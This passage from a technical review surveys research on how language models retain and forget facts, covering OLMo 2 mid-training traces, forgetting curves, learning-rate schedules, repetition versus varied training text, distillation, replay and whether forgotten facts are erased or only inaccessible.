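| After update 20,000 | about 9% | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The early documents initially had almost four times as strong an effect as the late ones but lost nearly four-fifths of it, while the late documents kept most of theirs. These differences almost cancel, which is why the finished model appears to have forgotten nothing. The average final effect over all 4,832 pairs was 0.0221, so documents inserted in between must have ended with a slightly stronger effect than either group in the table.

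The effect was at 68% of its peak 1,000 to 2,000 updates after exposure, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Only documents from the first half of the stage can be followed by 12,000 or more updates, so the last figure covers only documents learned at a fairly high learning rate.

The true losses are larger than these numbers show, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 updates later on average, and some of the effect had already gone by then. This may partly explain why the measured peak fell only fourfold between the two groups while the learning rate fell about tenfold.

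Banaei and colleagues stress that the cancellation also depends on the learning-rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, early and late documents would probably have reached similar peaks, and the late ones would have ended well above the early ones because less training followed them.

### Repetition, post-training and what the numbers measure

The effect grew nearly in proportion to the number of times a paper was inserted. Papers inserted 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times ended with effects of 0.023, 0.040, 0.080, 0.159, 0.328 and 0.726 nats per token. An effect of 0.726 makes a typical token about twice as probable. The spacing of the copies seemed to matter little. Four copies packed into 1% of the stage ended at 0.076, compared with 0.080 for four copies without that restriction, although the packed group had only 60 papers.

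Most of the average effect also survived post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official recipe, and the effect fell to 70% of its earlier value after supervised fine-tuning, recovered to 90% after direct preference optimisation and was 89% after reinforcement learning. These stages used low learning rates. Fine-tuning started at less than half the initial mid-training rate, and the later stages used less than a tenth of the fine-tuning rate. The effects for individual pairs were less stable than the average. Their sizes before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so the documents with the strongest traces were often different ones.

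All these figures measure the probability of whole documents. Banaei and colleagues did not ask the models any questions, and much of what the models retained may not be facts. For some papers, the team inserted the LaTeX source, the code that scientists typeset papers from, and then also scored text extracted from the PDF. The effect on the PDF text was only 35% as large (margin of error 10% to 53%). Both versions contain the same facts, so a good part of what the model retained must have been the form of the text. Facts could fade faster or more slowly than the form does.

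### Forgetting curves

An older experiment came closer to measuring facts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of first-generation OLMo models from checkpoints at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They slipped in passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and tracked the log-probability ℓ of a short phrase that completed a sentence about each passage. Some of these sentences repeated the passage word for word, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several statements. The share of the gain left t updates after the peak is

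R(t) = (ℓ at time t − ℓ before exposure) / (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before exposure)

R fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant a measures how fast the model forgets. Chang and colleagues call the forgetting a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. The model forgets fastest at first, and loses about the same share of the original gain with each doubling of the time. The OLMo 2 figures are similar, with a loss of very roughly 15 points per doubling.

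The 7-billion-weight model forgot more slowly at the last checkpoint. For word-for-word sentences after repeated exposure, a was 0.26 at the first checkpoint, 0.25 at the second and 0.20 at the third. But when Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, the advantage of the last one disappeared. It had forgotten more slowly because its updates were smaller, not because the model had become better at retaining facts.

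They also compared ten identical copies of a passage with ten paraphrases. The identical copies raised the log-probability more at first, even for sentences with new wording. But their gain faded faster, as measured by the decay constant, in seven of nine comparisons, and after 2,000 updates the two methods had reached a similar level. One of the remaining comparisons was a tie. In the other, which tested combining statements at the last checkpoint, the gain from paraphrases faded faster.

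Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, found a similar weakness in repeated text when training a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems, but after further training on everyday instructions, the version with repeated solutions lost 9.6 points more than the other. A third version was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and it lost nothing. These models could already do the mathematics, and the result did not hold for a skill that the model lacked. In that case, repetition mainly made learning worse, and the version with fresh solutions lost the most in later training. The experiment therefore only loosely supports the finding about facts.

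In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model to name the web page that a search query leads to, out of 201 million pages. How much the model forgot depended on the learning rate summed over all the updates since it had seen a query and its page together, whatever the batch size (the amount of text per update). They argue that forgetting should therefore be tracked by this sum rather than by the number of updates. They point out that this explains why Chang and colleagues saw forgetting slow down as the learning rate fell. It may also explain much of why Chang and colleagues found that models forget sooner with small batches, because cutting the batch to a sixteenth of its size means sixteen times as many updates for the same amount of text.

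When the learning rate decays, late material is well protected because few updates follow it, and those use a low rate. If the rate falls linearly to zero, as in OLMo 2's mid-training, then after a share s of the stage, the learning rate summed over the remaining updates is (1 − s)² of the stage's total. A document inserted halfway through has 50% of the updates ahead of it but only 25% of the summed rate. At the three-quarter mark, 25% of the updates remain but only about 6% of the summed rate.

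The protection is incomplete. On average, only about 1% of the summed learning rate remained after the last group of OLMo 2 documents, yet the group lost 18% of its peak. This is hard to explain unless forgetting is fastest right after exposure, as in Chang and colleagues' curves. Xu and colleagues studied pairs of queries and pages, so their clock based on summed learning rate still needs testing on facts in ordinary prose.

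### Comparing early and late exposure in pretraining

Earlier studies of pretraining disagreed about whether the order of the training data affects memorisation. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for studying training, found that a passage's position had little influence on whether a model memorised it word for word. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used a different method on the same models and found that they memorised the last batches best. The paper suggests that the falling learning rate is the cause.

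In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how long such facts last. They trained six models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, inserting book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times. Each model received the insertions during only one half or one quarter of its training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, though earlier checkpoints confirm that it had once learned them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one that had seen them throughout training.

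Some of this study's tests required the models to complete biographical details and answer trivia questions. Late exposure therefore seems to help models state facts, as well as raising the probability they assign to a text.

Wei and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the nearly flat line in OLMo 2, but the two studies cover very different stretches of training. In Wei and colleagues' runs, texts inserted in the first quarter reached the model when it had only begun to learn language, and at least 75 billion tokens followed. The OLMo 2 model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before it saw the documents, and it trained on at most 50 billion more afterwards, at a steadily falling learning rate. Wei and colleagues also found that models remembered a text less well in a run of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, given the same number of copies. This fits the idea that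 longer gaps between exposures give a model more time to forget.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, reviews mixed findings on whether models learn text more readily later in training. In one study, models absorbed text most readily between 10% and 20% of the way through training. In another, later checkpoints memorised text more readily, even when it was unlike their training data.

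All these studies look at chosen texts or passages. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary facts instead. They trained models on English Wikipedia and labelled every mention of a person, place or other entity, so they could look up when a model had seen two entities together. Every 20,000 updates, they asked a model with a billion weights questions from PopQA, a standard trivia set, and counted which facts it had gained or lost since the last test.

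The model gained and lost facts in every interval, including facts that appeared more than a thousand times in that interval. It gained the most in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest, but the pattern differed for some types of fact. For instance, its largest gain in facts about people's religions came in an earlier interval than its largest gain in facts about countries.

The late gains may not contradict the OLMo 2 result, in which documents had the least effect when the learning rate was lowest. Gottesman and colleagues counted correct answers, and a model gives the correct answer only once that answer is more probable than the alternatives. Many facts had also appeared earlier in training, so a weak final exposure, or just the smaller updates at the end, may have been enough to make the correct answer to a half-learned fact the most probable one. The study therefore shows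 when the model became able to answer, but it can't show that the last exposure taught it the fact. It also captures a limited range of knowledge, since its models answered only 7.4% of the PopQA questions correctly.

### Do models become worse at learning new facts?

Late facts would be at a further disadvantage if long pretraining made a model less able to learn them. But a model that learns little late in training may just have too low a learning rate. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemma 3 1B at nine learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0003. The model learned more about recent events as the rate rose to 0.00003, but did much worse at the highest rate.

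Chang and colleagues found that each exposure to a fact produced about the same immediate gain at all three pretraining checkpoints, even with a constant learning rate. The gain was larger in the model with 7 billion weights than in the one with 1 billion.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reached a gloomier conclusion with the same family of models. Part of each layer in a language model works like a store of many vectors, which it adds together in varying amounts. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly the layer draws on them:

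H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ)

Here p is each vector's average share of the total, and the final value is the sum of the entropies of all layers. A low value means the model relies heavily on a few vectors. Entropy fell steadily during pretraining, and Kim and colleagues suspected that new facts then keep overwriting the same heavily used vectors.

To test this, they took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and trained them further on biomedical abstracts. They mixed in a slightly modified set of Chang and colleagues' invented passages, ten times each. Later checkpoints learned less from the passages and lost more on six tests of general ability. The halfway checkpoint tended to end up best on both measures. Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting.

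Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, so the team's intervention is better evidence than these high correlations. After they boosted the less active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint, it learned more and forgot less but still did worse than the halfway checkpoint, so low entropy is probably only part of the cause.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Chang and colleagues measured the gain right after an exposure, during ordinary pretraining. Kim and colleagues measured what remained at the end of a run on unfamiliar material, so their measure of learning includes forgetting. They also trained every checkpoint at the same learning rate, which was a much larger increase for the final checkpoint, where the rate had fallen furthest. That increase, as well as the later stage of training, may have worsened the late models' results.

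Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem when they compared published checkpoints in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, so they also trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights whose learning rate always fell to zero. Longer pretraining still made these models more fragile. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights damaged the longer-trained models more, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

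Springer and colleagues found that the first-generation OLMo 1B did more than 2% worse on several standard tests after instruction tuning if it had been trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The 7B model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. These tests measure general ability, so they don't show that a heavily trained model will lose a particular fact. OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion tokens before mid-training, and its average document trace still mostly survived post-training.

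### Are late facts better retained?

A model retains a larger share of what it first learns from material seen late in training than from earlier material. The main reason seems to be that the remaining updates are few and small, and recency by itself explains less. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that models carry an internal signal of the order in which they learned things, but this is not evidence that the order helps them retain a fact.

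In OLMo 2's mid-training, late facts were retained better but started out weaker, and the two effects cancelled out, so better retention doesn't necessarily make late facts stronger. Xu and colleagues suggest showing a model the most important material late, but while the learning rate is still at least a quarter of its peak. If the rate falls linearly to zero, that means no later than three-quarters of the way through. This advice fits OLMo 2, where documents from the middle of the stage must have left slightly stronger traces, but nobody has tested it on facts in prose.

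The effect of a fact's position in training on a model's ability to answer questions about it is less certain. The best evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, but they often repeated their texts many times, so a fact that appears once or twice in mid-training might behave differently. None of these studies tested whether models could judge a proposed answer as true or false, so we don't know from them whether a model can still recognise an early fact that it no longer states.

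Learning a fact late in training also protects it only while later updates stay small. Xu and colleagues advise against raising the learning rate again for a new round of training, but developers often have to raise it to teach a model new material. How well the model retains older facts then depends on the new training, including how the new facts are written, according to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026).

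## What in later training decides whether earlier facts survive

To measure how much a model forgets of earlier facts with each round of new ones, O'Neill and colleagues taught models twenty invented facts, one at a time. Afterwards, the models correctly answered either 1% or 46% of the questions about the first nineteen, depending on the kind of text used to teach them.

### Twenty facts, one after another

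The main experiment used the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model. As in the team's tests with single facts, the model learned each fact either from one repeated statement or from 24 varied examples, which included consequences in an imagined situation and contrasts with common knowledge. Training on each new fact started from the weights produced by training on the previous one.

The test questions never appeared in training, and many required the model to apply the fact. One asked whether a container made of Zorvathine, a metal that melts when it gets cold, would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The retention figures all use strict grading, which accepts only the answer that the container would melt. Lenient grading also accepts reciting the fact about Zorvathine. Under strict grading, a model that can recite a fact but not apply it gets credit on only some of the questions.

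The updates used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,000-by-2,000 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction has 64,000 numbers in its two thin matrices, compared with 4 million in the full matrix. After each fact, the team merged the correction into the model's weights and started a new one for the next fact.

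Averaged over three runs, the final scores on the first nineteen facts were 1% for the model trained on repeated statements and 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. When the repeated-statement model failed every question about a fact, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Training on one sentence many times seems to have taught the model to produce that sentence in reply to almost anything, although it usually still gave the older statements a higher probability than it had before learning them.

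O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. Here the teacher and the student started as copies of the same model, and only the teacher had the new fact in its prompt. In the off-policy version, the teacher wrote the answers and the student learned to match its probabilities along them. In the on-policy version, the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied its own probabilities at each position in the student's text. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

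KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. It weights each token by its probability under P, which is the teacher's distribution in forward KL and the student's in reverse KL.

| Training method | Correct answers about facts 1–19 after fact 20 |
|---|---|
| Direct, repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
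| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| Direct, varied examples | 46% |

All three kinds of distillation used the prompts from the varied examples, so varied prompts alone don't preserve the earlier facts. But distillation may have been at a disadvantage because its teacher was the model from just before each update, which carried any damage from earlier updates.

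A wider comparison used the unmodified original model as the teacher and covered both kinds of data, all the training methods, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Across the fifteen combinations that worked, models with a larger gap between lenient and strict scores after one fact tended to retain less after twenty (a rank correlation of −0.68, with a 95% interval from −0.88 to −0.29). Training that produces recitation therefore also tends to produce forgetting, but a correlation across fifteen conditions doesn't show whether one causes the other.

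Interference between successive updates that use the same directions among the weights probably explains little of the forgetting. To test for it, O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty, from a method called O-LoRA, that pushes the input directions of each new correction towards right angles with those of the earlier ones. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Accuracy on questions that required applying or combining facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which is no clear gain. Even without the penalty, the overlap was low, close to the 0.006 or so expected between two random sets of sixteen directions in a model of this width.

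Research on model editing, which changes selected weights to replace a particular fact, gives another reason to doubt that separate directions are enough. The editing method AlphaEdit stores new facts in directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning removed AlphaEdit's edits more easily than those of MEMIT, a related method. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning can write freely into those unused directions. An edit stored there may therefore leave old facts intact but be easy to lose. Fine-tuning also removed a larger share of edits when the model had received more of them.

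### The earlier fact's wording against the later facts' wording

In the twenty-fact runs, every fact in a sequence had the same kind of training text, so varied examples could have helped by making the early facts more durable or by making the later training less destructive. O'Neill and colleagues separated these effects by teaching one fact, followed by ten others in a fixed order, and choosing the kind of text for the first fact independently of the kind for the other ten. They repeated this for 24 different first facts and three random seeds.

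| Form of the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points (interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varied examples for the first fact itself changed its accuracy by −2.4 points (interval −9.2 to 4.1, which includes zero). The two choices did not noticeably interact.

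These results are strong evidence that the later text decides how well the model can use an earlier fact, but they show only final scores, not how far each model's score fell. A fact taught by repetition starts with a lower strict score on questions that apply it. For it to finish level with the others, its score must have fallen less, or the later training must have raised it. The second is quite plausible, because ten rounds of varied examples also give the model practice in answering questions about odd new facts, which might improve its use of a fact it could previously only recite.

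Some of the wrong answers about earlier facts must also come from general damage to the model, which occurred even with the better kind of training. After the model was trained on twenty facts with varied examples, its accuracy on 100 general questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following a required format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy in using an unfamiliar fact in its prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. This damage doesn't explain all the wrong answers, because with each of the twenty facts back in the prompt, the model correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required applying or combining facts, compared with roughly 46% without the prompt.

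### Other evidence that paraphrased facts last longer

Several other studies suggest that the form of the earlier material does matter. Chang and colleagues usually saw faster fading after identical passages. This is compatible with the Qwen3 result, because they measured the speed of the decline, while O'Neill and colleagues measured the level at the end.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, come closer to a real conflict. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, for example making it name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. They then fine-tuned it on unrelated material. The edited facts mostly faded sooner than facts from pretraining. About 80% of the pretraining facts survived both the editing and the fine-tuning. Sheikh cites the same study as finding that edits trained with paraphrases survive later fine-tuning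 better.

That may be true of edits but not of the invented facts in the Qwen3 experiment. An edit replaces an answer that the model already gives confidently, often by changing a single layer. How well an edit survived depended a good deal on where that layer was relative to the ones fine-tuned later. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth of the model's 48, the edited facts survived about as well as the pretrained ones. When they fine-tuned five neighbouring layers at a time, the edits were damaged most if those layers surrounded the edited one.

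Edits made with ROME, a method that changes one layer, lasted best when the later training consisted of other short factual statements in the same format. O'Neill and colleagues' results with Qwen3 look like the reverse, perhaps because they repeated a single sentence, whereas Wen and Zhang used 3,000 different facts.

Sheikh's own experiments on mathematics suggest a more exact way to reconcile these results. The extra loss after repeated solutions appeared when later training continued the same LoRA correction. When Sheikh merged the correction into the weights and started a new one, as O'Neill and colleagues do after every fact, the difference nearly disappeared in the same stage of later training.

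Sheikh suggests that the cause is mechanical, since a change to one thin matrix alters the model in proportion to the size of the other matrix. Repetition had made one of the matrices about twice as large, so later updates moved the weights about 1.6 times as far. A new correction starts at the same small size in every model, but using one doesn't remove all the fragility. In a harsher test at three times the learning rate, the model with repeated solutions still lost 9.4 points more than the other model, even with a new correction.

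### How far the new training shifts the model's answers

O'Neill and colleagues warn that they did not control the size of their updates. Twenty-four training steps on one sentence push the weights in much the same direction each time, so they move the weights further than 24 steps on different examples. Varied examples might therefore protect earlier facts only because they change the model less.

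In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the kind of change that best predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, and then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could solve the task perfectly in many ways. The best predictor of how much it forgot about clothes was the shift in its answers on the digits, measured by the KL divergence from the original network to the retrained one, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

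How far the weights move is only part of the caveat, because two updates that move them equally far can do very different amounts of harm. Training on one sentence until the model produces it everywhere presumably changes the model's answers a lot. A better check on the Qwen3 result would therefore compare repeated and varied training that change the answers by the same amount, but nobody has yet run it.

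The same research explains why models tend to forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and tested it on six general benchmarks. As the new skill improved, the benchmark scores hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning.

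Reinforcement learning is on-policy, which means the model trains on answers it writes itself. Training makes the successful answers more likely, but it can only strengthen answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to settle on a solution near the starting point. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as one that also penalised its wrong answers. Two methods that used answers the model hadn't written caused more forgetting, whether or not they included wrong ones. Supervised training can have the same advantage as reinforcement learning. On the digits task, the team worked out which set of correct labels required the smallest shift, and ordinary supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

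All this concerns skills. Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching an unknown fact, because the model must produce the correct answer before it can be rewarded. A model that assigns the name Hoibalbali a probability of one in a hundred million will almost never write it. On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the teacher model has the fact in its prompt.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used such a method to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen. It then answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after training on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98%,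 80% and 7%. The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long.

The disaster scores measure how well the model learned the facts before any later training, so they may not contradict the Qwen3 experiment, where on-policy distillation retained less than direct training on varied examples. Shenfeld and colleagues did train a model in sequence, but on three skills rather than on facts. Self-distillation kept each skill, while supervised fine-tuning lost the earlier skill as training on the next began. Model size may also matter, since the teacher has to make good use of what is in its prompt. On chemistry questions, self-distillation was worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. The Qwen3 model had only 4 billion. Both studies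 found that on-policy distillation beats the off-policy kind, though they measured different things.

### Penalties on weight change, and replay

An older idea is to let the model train on whatever it likes but make it costly to change the weights that matter for old knowledge. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, minimises

loss on the new data + (k/2) × sum of ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, ωᵢ is an estimate of its importance to the old material, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, argue that for facts such a penalty only delays forgetting, while replay changes where the training ends.

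Their argument uses a simplified model with a single layer. Each token in a prompt adds support to each possible answer, and training gradually brings this support into line with how often the token and the answer occur together. Suppose that the people called John in the old data mostly studied mathematics, while those in the new data mostly studied physics. If the model trains only on the new data for long enough, the token "John" ends up pointing to physics, whatever it pointed to before. Replay changes the frequencies themselves. If a share α of the training text is new, the model settles towards

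(1 − α) × old frequencies + α × new frequencies

With 10% replay, a tenth of the old association remains at the end, and other parts of the name can help the model pick the right answer.

The claim about penalties needs qualifying, because a penalty can in principle move the end point too. Suppose a single weight was 0 before the new training, and the new data alone would bring it to 1, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)². With the penalty, it stops at 1/(1 + kω). If kω is 0.01, the weight stops at 0.99 and the old value is almost entirely lost. If kω is 1, it stops halfway, so the model keeps some of the old fact but can't fully learn the new one. Wang and colleagues recognise this trade-off, and argue that the old knowledge attached to a token survives only if every weight linking that token to a possible answer is important, which doesn't happen in a model that stores very many facts.

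Their experiments with real, though small, language models fit the theory. They trained models of 160 million and 500 million weights on invented biographies of 100,000 people, and then on biographies of 20,000 others. Elastic weight consolidation slowed early forgetting of the first group but did not change the final result. Replay reduced forgetting. Replaying one biography for every person worked better than replaying two for half of them, although the amount of text was the same.

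Replay is awkward when the old data are secret or too large to keep. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had the model write its own replay text before the new training began. They gave an instruction-tuned Llama model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages like those in its pretraining data, such as the start of a scientific abstract or a computer program. During the new training, they penalised any change in the model's predictions on these passages, measured by KL divergence. *RL's Razor* instead measures changes on the new task.

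The method almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge when the billion-weight Llama model learned a language for designing computer chips. Text from another developer's training data worked equally well with the KL penalty. When Marek and colleagues instead trained the model to predict that text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay, possibly because the text was also new to it. In a separate test on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, even though it updates fewer numbers.

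Wang and colleagues had much less success with replay text that a model generated from a generic opening marker. Even when this replay made up half of the training text, their smaller model gave the right first token for only 21% of details about the original people. The figure rose to 56% when they had the old model continue from short passages of the new biographies, chosen by how much attention the model gave them. When only a tenth of the text was replay, the two methods reached 13% and 22%.

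The studies differ in model size and in the form of the replay loss, but what they tested probably matters more. Marek and colleagues checked general benchmarks and the loss on broad kinds of text. A modest sample of a model's writing can represent these, but not 100,000 separate people. A model writing freely is also unlikely to mention Blue Striped Axzazari, a disease that appeared in its training data only a few times, near the end. Self-generated replay may therefore protect common knowledge much better than late or rare facts, unless the prompts bring those facts up.

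Replaying a small amount of the right material can substantially reduce forgetting. Sheikh mixed some of the original mathematics solutions into later training, as 6.25% of each batch. This prevented the extra loss from repetition in a mild round of training and cut it by 89% and 46% in two harsh ones.

Replay also requires spare capacity in the model. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, far more than a model that size can absorb, and then taught it Spanish. However they set the penalty, the model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Larger models and models trained on less text could keep both languages.

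### Learning rates and flatter solutions

A lower learning rate also slows learning, so a fair comparison of forgetting across rates requires training each model until it has learned the same amount. Marek and colleagues did this with small models trained first on English and then on Spanish, and found that lower rates still preserved more English. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without preserving more. With replay, models could train at a high rate and finish much sooner without the usual losses.

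Sheikh's results also suggest that the learning rate matters more than the length of training. The extra loss from repeated solutions stayed at about 10 to 13 points whether later training on instructions lasted twenty updates or a full pass through the data. At three times the learning rate, twenty updates raised it to 36 points.

More surprisingly, a *high* rate during pretraining also protected the small models later on, even though Marek and colleagues stopped pretraining at the same loss in each case. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer a reason. Near the end of pretraining the slope of the loss is small, so the harm from a modest later change is roughly

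increase in the old loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

The curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights change. Where the loss is flat, the weights can change somewhat before the model's old abilities suffer. This would also help explain why the size of the weight change alone predicted forgetting poorly in *RL's Razor*. For larger changes, the formula is only a rough guide, and it usually overestimated the damage in Watts and colleagues' tests.

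High learning rates tend to keep training out of sharply curved regions. Watts and colleagues also used sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low even after a small harmful change. Each step finds such a change, measures the slope of the loss at the changed weights, and uses that slope to update the original weights, which roughly doubles the computation. In a 60-million-weight model, later training on code raised the loss on the original text by 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining and by 0.5 after standard pretraining, for equal performance on the code. Within the amounts of text tested, the method also prevented the growing fragility that Watts and colleagues, like Springer and colleagues before them, saw in heavily trained models.

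Loss before any fine-tuning was lowest when the final decline in the learning rate took up about 20% of pretraining. But a decline of 5%, the shortest tested, gave a better balance between learning and forgetting afterwards. The falling rate that protects facts learned late in mid-training may therefore make the finished model easier to damage in the next round of training.

Because the sharpness-aware method takes a lot of compute, Watts and colleagues also tried using it for only the 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training. The resulting model scored slightly lower on general benchmarks, 42.9 compared with 43.2, but it forgot 31% and 22% less after fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems and 35% less after training on instructions. There was no improvement after fine-tuning on a collection of texts about music, and they do not know why. They measured forgetting by benchmark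 averages, which do not show whether the method helps a model retain any particular fact learned late in training.

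## Whether a forgotten fact is erased or only out of reach

A model that no longer names Hoibalbali as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari may have lost access to the fact. Its weights still link the disease to the drug, but some other change stops that link from determining the answer. Alternatively, the fact may have eroded, meaning the link itself has worn away. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from a falling test score which has happened. Access might return after a little training on something else, but the model has to learn an eroded fact again from its source. Either kind of loss can be partial, and both can affect the same fact at once.

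### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have five main ways to look for a fact that a model has stopped stating.

| Test | What a success suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model trains on other material and then answers correctly again | The fact survived in the weights, since the new text did not contain it | The other material may help the model guess |
| The text of the fact keeps a raised log-probability | Learning the fact left a trace that later updates have not removed | The trace may concern the wording or an unusual name, and the model may be unable to use it |
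| A different prompt brings out the answer | The weights hold enough to produce it with the right cue | The prompt may contain hints |
| The model relearns the fact quickly | The weights are closer to the fact than they were before it first learned it | The retraining supplies the answer, and familiar names or formats may account for the speed |
| A targeted change to the weights brings back the answer | A particular part of the later updates was hiding the fact | The change may simply move the model back towards its earlier state |

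Relearning is the weakest evidence that a fact survived when the retraining includes the fact itself. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased one of several logical clauses from networks. Training on the missing clause brought it back easily, whichever erasure method they had used. Training on data without the clause was more informative. It could bring the clause back after two of the methods, which had largely preserved how the network encoded it. After a third method, based on distillation, the network struggled to recover the clause even from data that included it.

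Failing all five tests wouldn't prove erosion either, because a better prompt or edit might still succeed. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a paper on private information in language models, uses "hidden" to mean only that the model does not reveal the information. This doesn't show whether the information is gone or intact.

### The first few hundred updates

Zucchet and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights on about 64,000 imaginary people, then fine-tuned it on new ones. Within about a hundred updates, its loss on the original people's details rose close to that of a model with no knowledge of individuals, as if what it had learned about them had been erased. Its accuracy on those details stayed above zero, however, so some knowledge must have remained.

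They first suspected that learning about new people had disrupted attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it draws on at each point. This could have left the old facts intact but out of reach. However, the attention patterns hardly changed. They then trained a much simpler network, without attention, to match 8,192 keys to values, and its recall collapsed in the same way when it had to learn new pairs. They concluded that new facts corrupt the old associations in the feed-forward layers, where the model stores facts.

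That shows where the damage is, but not whether it is permanent, because an update could shift all the stored facts together and leave their arrangement intact. Replay partly restored the old knowledge, but it used biographies of the same 64,000 people, so the model could have been relearning them. Unfamiliar subjects seem to be part of the cause, because when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people it had seen only rarely in pretraining, there was no collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

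Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on questions and answers about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates.

To test whether the old facts had survived, the researchers took copies of the model from throughout its training on the new people. They trained each copy briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 updates, and to 96% for copies from the end of that training. If the model had lost the facts, accuracy would have stayed near zero. The recovery test was also harder than the original one, because it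 required the whole answer and the original scored only the first token.

Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". In their view, the model had kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The four points still missing at the end probably reflect erosion of the knowledge itself.

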